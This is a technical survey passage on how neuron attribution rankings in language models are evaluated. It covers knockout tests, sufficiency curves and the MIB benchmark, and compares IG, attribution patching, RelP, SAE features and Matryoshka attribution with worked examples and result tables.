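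Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, measured the quality of the neuron ranking separately from the quality of the classifier. They used the Linear, Gaussian and Probeless methods on multilingual BERT, in 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. They paired each of the classifiers that come with the Linear and Gaussian methods with all three rankings, the reverse of each ranking, and a random order.

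In about half of the combinations, the proper rankings did best, the reversed ones did worst and the random one fell in between, as expected. In the others, one classifier with a random or reversed ranking was more accurate than the other classifier with its own best ranking. Often the Gaussian classifier won this way because it was better at memorising which words had which label, as a test with random labels showed, which is unrelated to the quality of the neurons. In other cases, the activations didn't follow a bell curve, so the Gaussian classifier failed and the Linear classifier won even with bad neurons. A standard evaluation tests each ranking with its own classifier, so these differences would look like differences between the rankings.

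Using the same classifier for every ranking removes part of this bias, but the classifier may still favour rankings that come from a similar one. It also measures only whether the neurons contain information about tense, and the model may not use it. Antverg and Belinkov therefore tried to change the tense of the model's predictions. They moved each selected neuron's activation from its average for one tense towards its average for the other, with larger steps for higher-ranked neurons. They counted a success when the model predicted the same word in a different form, such as "made" instead of "makes".

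Changing 50 neurons chosen by Probeless for Spanish gender in layer 2 made 49% of predictions wrong, and 37% of all predictions were the right word with the wrong gender. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero made only 1% of predictions wrong, and none of those errors were in gender. In most cases, Probeless changed more predictions in the intended way than the other two rankings and needed fewer neurons to do it, although it usually did worse than them when the rankings were tested with a classifier. The Gaussian ranking was the best of the three for small sets of neurons in the classifier test but usually came last in the interventions.

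## Does switching off the chosen neurons remove the prediction?

If a method has found the neurons behind the prediction "Dublin", switching them off should make "Dublin" less likely. This knockout test is the most common check on a neuron ranking, and Dai and colleagues' suppression experiment had the same form. A researcher scores every neuron, sets the activations of the top k to zero, reruns the model, and compares the drop in the prediction's probability with the drop from switching off k other neurons. Most neurons barely affect any one prediction, so it is easy to outperform a random draw, and the result depends heavily on whether the other neurons are chosen at random or by a competing method.

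### Ten neurons from each of eight scores

Yu and Ananiadou ran the test on eight static scores, which need only the model's weights and the activations from one forward pass. They took trivia questions whose answers are languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months, and kept 1,350 sentences for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B in which the model ranked the right answer among its top ten tokens and above every other word of the same type. For each sentence, they switched off the ten MLP neurons with the highest scores.

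Several of the scores apply the unembedding matrix to vectors from the middle of the model, skipping the later layers. In the table, $p(w\mid z)$ is the probability of the answer $w$ when the matrix acts directly on a vector $z$, and $r$ is the residual stream just before the neuron's MLP block adds its output. The rank of $w$ in the value vector $v_i$ is its position in a list of all tokens ordered by how strongly $v_i$ promotes them.

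Each cell lists the answer's mean reciprocal rank, mean probability and mean log probability. The reciprocal rank is 1 if the answer is the model's top token, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. Switching off the neurons chosen by a good attribution score should lower all three.

| Score | Formula | GPT2-large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | – | 0.361, 7.1%, −3.15 | 0.551, 21.5%, −2.24 |
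| Log probability increase | $\log p(w\mid r+a_iv_i)-\log p(w\mid r)$ | 0.201, 3.4%, −4.06 | 0.312, 9.2%, −3.91 |
| Probability increase | $p(w\mid r+a_iv_i)-p(w\mid r)$ | 0.219, 3.7%, −3.92 | 0.345, 10.0%, −3.57 |
| Log probability | $\log p(w\mid a_iv_i)$ | 0.214, 3.6%, −3.91 | 0.339, 10.8%, −3.35 |
| Activation × inverse rank | $\lvert a_i\rvert/\mathrm{rank}_w(v_i)$ | 0.232, 4.0%, −3.80 | 0.389, 13.0%, −3.06 |
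| Inverse rank | $1/\mathrm{rank}_w(v_i)$ | 0.306, 5.8%, −3.40 | 0.493, 18.1%, −2.49 |
| Length of value vector | $\lVert v_i\rVert$ | 0.363, 7.1%, −3.14 | 0.549, 21.3%, −2.25 |
| Activation × length | $\lvert a_i\rvert\,\lVert v_i\rVert$ | 0.394, 8.1%, −3.06 | 0.523, 22.6%, −2.39 |
| Activation | $\lvert a_i\rvert$ | 0.439, 8.6%, −3.10 | 0.529, 22.9%, −2.35 |

Switching off the ten neurons ranked highest by log probability increase, the score that Yu and Ananiadou propose, cut the answer's average probability in Llama-7B from 21.5% to 9.2%. Switching off the ten most active neurons raised it to 22.9%. A very active neuron has a large effect on the output, but if it promotes "London" or "Paris", switching it off makes "Dublin" more likely. The tokens that a neuron's value vector promotes matter most. Inverse rank uses only this information, so it picks the same ten neurons for every question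 with the answer "Dublin", yet switching them off still lowered the probability to 18.1%. Choosing neurons by inverse rank multiplied by activation lowered it to 13.0%.

Mean probability and mean log probability can move in opposite directions. In Llama-7B, removing the most active neurons raised the mean probability but lowered the mean log probability. This happens when likely answers become slightly more likely and unlikely ones become much less likely. If one answer goes from 50% to 55% and another from 1% to 0.5%, the mean probability rises, but the mean log probability falls because it depends on relative changes, and halving is a larger relative change than a 10% increase.

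The same difference explains why probability increase and log probability increase select neurons at different depths. Raising a probability from 0.1% to 0.4% adds 1.39 to its logarithm, the same as raising it from 10% to 40%, but it adds only 0.3 percentage points to the probability, compared with 30. Yu and Ananiadou moved the last token's vector from its starting value to its final value in 60 equal steps. Log probability rose roughly linearly over the first 40 steps, while most of the rise in probability came in the last 20. Probability increase therefore selected neurons only from layers 23 to 31 of Llama-7B, while log probability increase also selected some from earlier layers, starting at layer 17.

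Log probability increase beats activation size by a large margin in both models. The top three scores are much closer together, and the published results have no error bars, so their order is less certain. Yu and Ananiadou compared only static scores, and they acknowledge that a comparison with gradient-based methods and causal mediation analysis, the family that includes activation patching, is still missing. Their results therefore don't show whether log probability increase would beat integrated gradients (IG) or attribution patching.

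### Neurons that write the answer and neurons that activate them

All eight scores look for value neurons, which write the answer into the residual stream themselves. To find the query neurons that activate them, Yu and Ananiadou use the fact that a value neuron's input is also a sum. If neuron $j$ in an earlier layer adds $a_jv_j$ to the residual stream, its contribution to the input of value neuron $i$ is

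$$a_j\,(k_i\cdot v_j)$$

A neuron with an activation of 2 and an inner product of 0.5 adds 1 to the value neuron's input. This is approximate because the formula omits the normalisation before the MLP block and the extra multiplication in gated MLPs such as Llama's.

Yu and Ananiadou apply the same idea to attention heads, which they divide into neuron-like units. The late MLP value neurons got most of their input from middle and later attention layers, and the important attention units got most of theirs from MLP neurons in early and middle layers. For "Dublin", this would mean early neurons extract something from the prompt, attention carries it to the last token, and late neurons turn it into the answer.

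For each sentence, they switched off the 1,000 highest-scoring query neurons in the shallower layers. The answer's probability fell by 95% in both models, compared with 1.1% for 1,000 random neurons. Switching off 100 value units in the MLP blocks and 200 in attention instead lowered the probability by more than 99%, compared with 0.14% for random units.

A neuron can be essential to an answer without promoting it. One of GPT2-large's value neurons promotes "Chile", "Finland", "Ireland" and other country names, but Yu and Ananiadou found the tokens that most query neurons promote hard to interpret. Picking neurons by reading their value vectors would therefore miss most query neurons.

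The drop from removing query neurons could also come from general damage, because early neurons can affect many predictions at once. Yu and Ananiadou checked for this with attention heads. In Llama-7B, removing the heads for one type of answer lowered the probability of those answers by 48%, but lowered that of unrelated answers by only 9%. They did not report the same check for neurons. Llama-7B does provide some indirect evidence against general damage, since only one query neuron ranked in the top 300 for more than half of the capital-city questions. If a few general-purpose neurons caused every drop, the same ones should have kept appearing.

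### When removing 100 neurons changes almost nothing

Knockouts don't always have such large effects. Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models*, compared neuron attribution with instance attribution, which looks for the training examples that most influenced a prediction. For neuron attribution they used Dai and colleagues' IG score. To get neurons from instance attribution, they took the neuron with the highest IG score for each of the most influential training examples.

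They fine-tuned three small language models to choose between labels in fact-checking, natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and multiple-choice question answering. They then switched off 100 neurons for each prediction. The table gives the percentage of predictions that stayed the same, so lower numbers are better. The last column uses influence functions, one of two instance attribution methods in the study.

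| Model | Task | Random neurons | IG neurons | Neurons from influential examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | Fact-checking | 99.93 | 67.80 | 98.60 |
| OPT-125m | Inference | 99.77 | 94.99 | 99.76 |
| OPT-125m | Question answering | 99.34 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Pythia-410m | Fact-checking | 99.93 | 99.84 | 100.0 |
| Pythia-410m | Inference | 99.90 | 99.82 | 99.91 |
| Pythia-410m | Question answering | 99.65 | 99.84 | 99.75 |
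| BLOOM-560m | Fact-checking | 99.80 | 68.80 | 95.20 |
| BLOOM-560m | Inference | 99.89 | 94.69 | 99.95 |
| BLOOM-560m | Question answering | 99.48 | 99.67 | 99.75 |

IG clearly beat random neurons at fact-checking in two of the models and had a small advantage in inference. In Pythia it made almost no difference, and in question answering it did slightly worse than chance in all three models. Neurons from influential examples were usually no better than random ones. Yu and colleagues also found that most of the neurons from influential examples were among those IG had chosen directly. IG chose the neurons in both cases, so this overlap isn't independent support for it.

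The researchers also reversed the test, switching off every neuron in the MLP layer except the one with the highest score. Between 65% and 89% of predictions remained, depending on the model and task. Keeping a random neuron instead worked about as well, so it would be a mistake to credit the highest-scoring neuron with these predictions. In OPT-125m, for example, 88.80% of inference predictions remained with the highest-scoring neuron and 88.77% with a random one. Yu and colleagues conclude that attention supplies much of what the model needs. If "the MLP layer" means a single layer, the other MLP blocks could also have contributed.

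This result differs from Yu and Ananiadou's large drops partly because of the measure. The predicted label stays the same as long as it is more probable than a few other labels, even if its probability falls a lot.

### Recent studies mostly compare with random neurons

Many applied studies use one attribution method to find neurons for some ability, then confirm the choice by switching those neurons off. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, looked for neurons that help a model tell true answers from false ones. They computed IG scores for the right and wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and picked neurons that consistently scored higher for the right answer. They then set those neurons to zero.

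| Model | Neurons removed | TruthfulQA accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.7% → 58.6% | 62.1% → 62.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.6% → 49.9% | 51.9% → 44.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.8% → 49.4% | 50.8% → 28.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.2% → 43.3% | 61.3% → 53.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 181 | 58.1% → 50.0% | 45.2% → 44.7% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.9% → 49.4% | 58.7% → 55.7% |

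Removing the same number of random neurons changed TruthfulQA accuracy by less than one point in every model, so the chosen neurons clearly matter for the task, but it is less clear that they have anything to do with truth. Each question had two options, labelled A and B, so guessing would score 50%, and OLMo-2-7B was barely above that before the knockout. Removing its 655 chosen neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on TruthfulQA but by 22.7 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options, where accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. Li and colleagues take the losses on other tests as evidence of a general truth mechanism. A simpler explanation for this model is that the neurons help it answer multiple-choice questions. Comparing them with neurons that IG selects for a multiple-choice task unrelated to truth would help distinguish the two explanations.

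The researchers also tuned the selection threshold by hand for each model. They had noticed that high thresholds left too few neurons to have much effect, while low ones damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. If they used these effects to choose the threshold, the size of the final drop partly reflects that choice.

*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* has a similar problem on a larger scale. The study ranked units in the MLP and attention blocks of seven models by gradient times activation and removed the top 0.5%, which is 5,570 units in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on most tasks. Llama's accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two possible answers per question, fell from 83% to 0%. Guessing would get about half of the questions right, so a score of 0% suggests that the model had stopped giving valid answers,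 not just that it had lost the ability PIQA tests.

As one control, the study removed random neurons, which sometimes had large effects. On a law exam, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 14.2% to 43.6% and lowered that of Gemma-3-12B from 39.8% to 7.4%. Random neurons are unlikely to have held or suppressed that much legal knowledge, so accuracy probably depends a lot on whether the model answers in the expected format. Also, 2,055 of Llama's 5,570 units were in the top 0.5% for all seven tasks, including translation and mathematics. As a second control, the researchers tested each task's units on the other six tasks. When they left out the units shared by all seven, removing a task's remaining units lowered accuracy mainly on that task. This is better evidence than the comparison with random neurons that the remaining units matter to a particular task.

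In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) compared their method with other scores, but not with random neurons, IG or patching. To find neurons for hate speech in GPT2-large, they averaged the model's final hidden states over 2,000 hateful sentences and fed the average back in as an input. They scored each neuron by how much zeroing it changed the log probabilities of hateful words. They then removed the ten highest-scoring neurons and tested whether the model could still predict the last token of each of ten hateful sentences.

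Switching off NEAT's neurons lowered the average probability of the right token to 0.0005%, compared with 10% for neurons chosen by the best competing score, which is based on single sentences. But GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so a uniform guess would give each one 0.002%. A model that does worse than that on every test sentence may have lost much more than the ability to predict hate speech, and the test included no ordinary sentences that could rule this out. Kavuri and colleagues report testing neurons on the sentence they were selected from in only one case, and there switching off the competing score's neurons lowered the probability more. NEAT's advantage was that a single set of neurons worked on all ten sentences.

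Their experiment on gender is more convincing because biographies of women serve as a control. Removing 11 "male" neurons lowered the model's accuracy on biographies of men from 98% to 5%, while accuracy on biographies of women rose from 95% to 99%. However, the researchers had selected these neurons for their effect on words such as "he" and "father", and the test measured whether the model preferred masculine or feminine words. So the experiment mainly confirms that the effect carries over from an averaged vector to real biographies.

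*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) separates selection from testing more carefully. It ranks neurons in two MLP blocks by attribution patching on one set of examples and tests the top k on another, so neurons that scored well by luck have no advantage. The test also matches the score, because attribution patching estimates the effect of freezing a neuron while the rest of the model responds to a patch, and the researchers then actually freeze the neurons. However, they compare the result with two random draws of k neurons, which are too few to show much about how random sets vary. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* instead justifies using attribution patching by citing the method's near state-of-the-art results on a public benchmark. Those results are evidence about the method in general, but not about the neurons it selected in this case.

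### What a knockout test rewards

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that common ways of evaluating attribution scores contain logical errors that make comparisons unfair. Knockout tests can be unfair because they favour scores that estimate the effect of the same knockout. If the test zeroes one neuron, no score can beat the measured effect of zeroing each neuron, because that score is what the test measures.

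With more neurons, this advantage can disappear. Suppose either neuron A or neuron B is enough to add 1 to the output, as in the OR network, and C and D each add 0.3 independently, for a total of 1.6. Single-neuron ablation gives A and B a score of 0 and ranks C and D first, while joint IG gives A and B 0.5 each and ranks them first.

| Neurons removed | Drop with the ablation ranking | Drop with the joint IG ranking |
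|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The ablation ranking does better if the researcher removes one neuron, and joint IG does better if the researcher removes two or three, so a test at a single value of k could favour either method. Testing every pair would reveal that A and B can each compensate for the other's removal, but a large model has too many pairs to test.

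In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found a group of six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing any one neuron did almost no damage, but removing all six changed the probability of the model's top word by 42 percentage points on average, from a starting average of 57%. Removing six random neurons usually changed it very little. Gradient times activation helped them find the group even though each neuron had little effect alone. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in every layer for each of ten million prompts, then looked for neurons that repeatedly appeared together. A neuron with a small score could still be kept if the others in its layer scored lower.

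A larger drop doesn't always mean that a set contains more of what the model uses. Shilov and colleagues measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. The median was 4.99 after they removed the six neurons, but only 3.15 after they removed all the MLP neurons in the same six layers except four that rank among the highest-scoring on more than 20% of prompts. The larger removal included the six neurons but changed the predictions less, presumably because it also removed neurons that had the opposite effect.

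Yu and Ananiadou's scores suggest that such opposition is common. For capital-city questions in Llama-7B, the MLP neurons' positive scores add up to 77.6, but negative scores reduce the total to 5.1. The top 100 neurons contribute 6.3, only 8% of the positive total, yet removing them is enough to eliminate the net support for the answer. The knockout therefore can't show that the neurons contributing the other 92% are irrelevant.

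The replacement value can also bias the comparison. Zeroing favours scores with a baseline of zero, such as knowledge-neuron scores, over scores that compare two prompts. For example, patching between prompts about Ireland and France is meant to find the neurons that separate "Dublin" from "Paris", so it may leave out a neuron that promotes capital cities in general. A zeroing test counts that omission as a mistake.

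## How few neurons are enough to reproduce the behaviour?

Researchers can reverse a knockout test by keeping the chosen neurons and ablating all the others. If 100 neurons out of several hundred thousand can still make a model prefer "Dublin" to "Paris", they are sufficient for that preference. Small sets are easier to study, so many researchers judge a ranking by how few of its top neurons are sufficient.

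### Sufficiency curves

A researcher keeps the top 10 neurons and ablates the other candidates, then repeats this with the top 100 and so on, plotting how much of the behaviour returns each time. The usual measure is faithfulness, which is 0 when every candidate is ablated and 1 for the full model. Completeness is the same measure calculated with the chosen neurons ablated and the others kept, and it should be 0.

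Suppose a model has four neurons, which add 4, 2, 1 and −3 to the logit of "Dublin" minus the logit of "Paris". This difference is 4 with all of them on and 0 with all of them ablated. The −3 neuron ranks last by signed score and second by absolute size. The table shows the faithfulness of each ranking.

| Neurons kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by signed score | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1 |
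| Ranked by absolute size | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

Faithfulness rises above 1 when the kept neurons favour "Dublin" more strongly than the full model does, because the neuron that opposes "Dublin" is missing. A value of exactly 1 can also be misleading. The first neuron alone gives this value, but only because the effects of the other three happen to cancel out.

In this example the contributions are additive, so the faithfulness and completeness of any set sum to 1, and completeness adds no information. Completeness is informative in the OR network, where either of two neurons can produce the whole output. Keeping only one of them gives a faithfulness of 1, but ablating only that neuron leaves the output unchanged, so completeness is also 1, rather than the 0 that additive contributions would give. The set is sufficient even though it omits a neuron that the model uses just as much.

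To compare rankings without choosing a single size, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, take the area under the whole curve. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness when a proportion $k$ of the model is kept, their two scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when the kept parts perform the task better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower when they behave more like the full model, including where some of the full model's own parts reduce its performance. If the points in the table are joined with straight lines, the signed ranking has a better CPR than ranking by absolute size (1.19 versus 0.63) but a worse CMD (0.44 versus 0.38).

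### A benchmark for whole heads and blocks

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) applies these scores to four tasks: naming the person who receives a gift, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and answering school science questions from an easy and a hard set. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. MIB does not test every model on every task, because there is little point in looking for the mechanism of an ability a model lacks. GPT-2 small, for example, gets only 6% of the colour questions right.

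The main results concern whole attention heads and MLP blocks, or the connections between them, not single MLP neurons. Mueller and colleagues keep between 0.1% and 100% of the connections and give the rest the values they have on a counterpart prompt. The table shows CMD, so lower is better. A dash means the method took too much compute to run.

| Method | Units ranked | Gift, GPT-2 | Gift, Qwen | Colours, Qwen | Arithmetic, Llama | Hard science, Llama |
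|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Activation patching | Connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| Attribution patching | Connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching with IG | Connections | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | Connections | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Attribution patching | Heads and blocks | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
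| Attribution patching with IG | Heads and blocks | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

The version with IG averages the gradient over five steps between the two prompts, and it had the best overall results on both CPR and CMD. Exact activation patching did much worse than its approximation in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because they ran it on too few examples, since it is so slow. They also point out that it measures the effect of each connection separately, which may not predict well what happens when thousands of connections change at once.

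The gap between connections and whole units mostly reflects how the benchmark counts size. Keeping one head counts as keeping all of its outgoing connections, so selecting whole heads reaches the size limit quickly. The gap therefore doesn't show that attribution scores are less accurate for heads than for connections.

As in knockout tests, attribution methods do better when they use the same kind of activations as the evaluation. For the gift task in GPT-2, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when it used activations from the counterpart prompt, as the test does, and 0.29 when it used average activations.

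Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to perform the gift task through a circuit they had specified, so they knew which connections were correct. A score of 1 means a method ranks every correct connection above every incorrect one, and guessing should score 0.5. One IG variant scored 0.81, plain attribution patching 0.73, and activation patching 0.28.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, among later entries to the benchmark, combining several rankings and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well.

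### About a hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

The strongest evidence that a few individual neurons can be enough comes from Arora and colleagues' study of Llama 3.1 8B. The model has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb after four kinds of prompt, from "The parents" (followed by "are") to "The secretaries near the cars" (followed by "have"). Each prompt is paired with one whose subject has the opposite number. The researchers ranked neurons on 300 pairs of each kind and tested them on 40 others, replacing every MLP neuron outside the chosen set with its average activation.

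Arora and colleagues suggest that measuring activations before the down projection works better because the nonlinearity acts on each entry separately. The IG scores fit this explanation. Before the down projection, they had more extreme values and came from many layers, while the top scores for MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two layers. Because a few neurons had very high scores, a small set could account for a large part of the effect.

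With ten-step IG, it still took somewhat more neurons than sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to reproduce the behaviour. RelP, which takes one backward pass instead of ten, closed this gap and reached near-perfect faithfulness and completeness with about 200 neurons. According to the paper's summary, a set on the order of 100 is enough to control the behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so a five-token prompt has about 2.3 million units when each token position is counted separately, and 200 is roughly one in 11,000 of them.

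This is a strikingly small number, and similar results in Gemma-2 2B and 9B make it less likely to be a quirk of one model. RelP also beat IG when the researchers ranked neurons without counterpart prompts, using a baseline of zero. But three features of the test make the task easier than "reproducing the behaviour" suggests:

- The attention heads stay on. The 200 neurons recover what the MLP neurons contribute, with attention still moving information from "secretaries" to the end of the prompt.
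- The other neurons keep their average activations. If the averages come from similar sentences, they can still carry the information that a verb should come next.
- The measure compares only two forms of one verb. Neurons that make the model predict a verb at all affect both logits, so they may not be needed.

A small set of neurons can also have complicated connections. When Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and kept only some of the connections between them, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

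Many of the neurons appear relevant to grammar. In a set of 500 neurons for prompts like "The secretaries near the cars", one neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages and scores highly at the subject. The neurons with the highest scores at the last noun are mostly in late layers. The automatic descriptions are less reliable. The description of the top-scoring neuron at the subject mentions the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can"), but the researchers looked at examples and found that its activation goes negative on plural subjects in English.

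### Neurons or sparse features?

A year earlier, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, concluded that SAE features are better units than neurons for studying facts. They tested Gemma-2 2B and 9B on prompts from ParaRel, the dataset behind the original knowledge-neuron work. Zeroing the features they selected from the residual stream after the MLP block lowered the probability of the right answer by about 85%, nearly twice the drop from zeroing selected neurons. Zeroing only the top feature lowered it by about 60%, three times the drop from zeroing only the top neuron.

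This doesn't contradict the result on subject-verb agreement, because the tests differ in several ways.

| | *The Knowledge Microscope* | *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Recalling facts | Choosing a singular or plural verb |
| Test | Remove the chosen units | Keep the chosen units, and also remove them |
| How features are chosen | Highest activations | IG or RelP |
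| How neurons are chosen | An earlier neuron-locating method | IG or RelP |
| What replaces an ablated neuron | Zero | Its average activation |

The most important difference may be the size of the units. The residual stream after an MLP block contains everything that earlier attention and MLP blocks have added, so removing one of its features can remove contributions from many layers. A neuron contributes to only one block. It is fairer to compare neurons with features that the SAE extracts from the MLP activations. Removing those features still lowered the probability by about 77%, compared with about 45% for neurons, so unit size can't explain the whole gap.

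Some of the remaining gap could come from the ablation procedure. To remove a feature, Chen and colleagues convert the activations into features, set the chosen ones to zero, and give the model a reconstruction from the rest. An SAE's reconstruction is never perfect, so the model may lose some probability even when no feature is removed. Chen and colleagues also compared sets chosen by different rules, and a better attribution method might have found more influential neurons. In the agreement study, switching from IG to RelP eliminated the advantage of features.

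Their other main argument is that features are easier to interpret. They asked a language model to predict when each unit would be active, and the correlation between predicted and actual activations was about 0.6 for features, four times the value for neurons. A sufficiency curve can't be evidence against this, because a small set of neurons may be sufficient even if each neuron also does many unrelated things.

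In a second part of MIB, the researchers propose an intermediate step in the model's reasoning, such as working out which position in a list holds the right answer. They train a mask to choose the units that carry this step, copy those units' values from another prompt, and check whether the answer changes as predicted. For the position step on easy science questions in Llama, copying plain coordinates of the residual stream produced the predicted answer 69% of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 55% for SAE features. For carrying the one in Gemma's additions, the two were almost equal (33% and 32%). Mueller and colleagues call these coordinates neurons, but they are not MLP neurons. The results are therefore evidence against SAE features being a general improvement, but they don't show that MLP neurons are better.

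### Learning which neurons to keep

All the rankings so far come from measuring or estimating effects. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora and colleagues train a ranking directly on the sufficiency test. Each unit starts with a score of 0, and every training step has four parts:

1. Draw a random budget $k$, the number of units to keep, and a random pair of prompts.
2. Turn each score $s_i$ into a weight $\alpha_i=\sigma(s_i+c_k)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $c_k$ is set so that the weights add up to $k$.
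3. Run the model on the first prompt, but mix each unit's value with its value on the second prompt. A weight of 0.7 keeps 70% of what the unit computes and takes 30% from the other prompt.
4. Measure how strongly the model still favours the right answer, and use the gradient to adjust the scores.

For example, scores of 2, 0 and −2 give weights of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when the budget is 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 when it is 2. Every weight grows with the budget, so the smaller sets fit inside the larger ones, like the nested dolls in the name. Because the budget changes at every step, the scores must give an order that works at all sizes. Older methods train a mask for one size, usually by adding a penalty for keeping too much, and must train again for each new size.

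The method is closely related to IG mathematically. After one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores rank the units in the same order as a version of IG that gives more weight to the middle of the path. Further training moves the ranking away from IG's because it computes new gradients with the less useful units already partly replaced.

On MIB's official leaderboard, which uses a hidden set of prompts, Matryoshka attribution had an average CPR of 5.6 for connections, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. Arora and colleagues also extended the benchmark to individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, on four agreement tasks and four arithmetic tasks. The next table averages their results over the eight tasks.

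It also includes a score called compactness, which is how often the kept units still rank the right answer above the wrong one, averaged over set sizes on a logarithmic scale. The range from 100 to 1,000 neurons therefore counts as much as the range from 10,000 to 100,000.

| Method | CPR, single neurons | Compactness, single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Input times gradient | 1.49 | 0.48 |
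| IG | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| AttnLRP | 1.63 | 0.54 |
| Node Pruning (older mask) | 2.85 | 0.19 |
| DBM (older mask) | 4.76 | 0.25 |
| Matryoshka, standard budgets | 6.22 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka, more small budgets | 3.90 | 0.62 |

AttnLRP is a relative of RelP that also passes credit through the attention weights. Input times gradient here is the same as attribution patching.

Matryoshka attribution does much better than IG on CPR, but IG is slightly better on compactness unless training samples small budgets more often. Even then, the two are almost level. The 5,000 training steps therefore gave little improvement over IG in finding the fewest neurons that preserve the right answer. A version that used the same procedure but never updated the scores had a CPR of 1.51, nearly the same as IG, so the gain in CPR comes from learning.

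The older masks do badly on compactness partly because each was trained for a single size. In a separate test on whole heads and blocks, the researchers trained DBM and Node Pruning at many sizes and used the best fit for each. This narrowed Matryoshka's lead in CPR from 0.59 to 0.21 over DBM and from 0.44 to 0.21 over Node Pruning. It also took about 50 times as much computation as Matryoshka attribution.

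Arora and colleagues ranked SAE features with the same methods. Over the same eight tasks, the average CPR was 5.83 with Matryoshka attribution and 1.20 with IG. Both scores are a little lower than those for neurons. CPR compares equal proportions of units, not equal numbers, so these scores don't show whether neurons or SAE features give the smaller set.

In the test on heads and blocks, exact activation patching had an average CPR of about 1.14 with noising but only 0.28 with denoising, almost the same as a random order. This is odd because denoising is supposed to test sufficiency, which is what CPR measures. Denoising probably scored low because, if a behaviour needs twenty components together, restoring any one of them has almost no effect, so the scores barely distinguish the twenty from the rest.

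### More correct, or only better at the test?

A CPR of 6.22 means that the kept neurons, averaged over set sizes, favour the right answer about six times as strongly as the full model does. It doesn't mean that the method reproduces the behaviour six times as well. Training raises the score by keeping neurons that push towards the right answer and replacing those that push against it, as in the signed ranking of the four invented neurons.

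MIB's other score would penalise this heavily. Since $|1-f|$ is never smaller than $f-1$,

$$\mathrm{CMD}\ \ge\ \int_0^1 (f(k)-1)\,dk=\mathrm{CPR}-1$$

The winning CPR of 5.6 therefore implies a CMD of at least about 4.6, whereas random connections score about 0.7. By CMD, where lower is better, a random set would better serve someone who wants to know how the full model decides, including what lowers its performance. It would be absurd to conclude that the random ranking is better, but the comparison shows how far a circuit with a CPR this high is from matching the full model.

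CPR is also a poor measure of how few neurons are enough. Arora and colleagues note that it measures area on a linear scale, so sets containing more than half of the neurons determine half of the score. Even a random order gets about 0.25, because the curve must reach 1 once every neuron is included. Arora and colleagues introduced compactness for this reason.

These are faults in the target, which a researcher could change. The training procedure accepts any loss that has a gradient, so it could instead minimise the distance from the full model's output. Arora and colleagues defend direct training by citing Bilodeau and colleagues, who proved a theorem on the limits of complete, linear methods such as IG and recommend optimising for the task at hand. If "right" means sufficient, this defence seems correct, because a set that still produces the answer on prompts it wasn't trained on is sufficient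 on those prompts, however the researcher found it.

This success is little evidence that the ranking is "right" in the other senses. In the OR network, either neuron alone is a best set of size one, and the training objective gives no reason to prefer one or to rank the other highly afterwards. A method can therefore score perfectly while ranking last a neuron that the model uses all the time. Attribution patching and IG are not trained on the test, but researchers usually compute them with the same logit difference and counterpart prompts, so they aren't neutral either.

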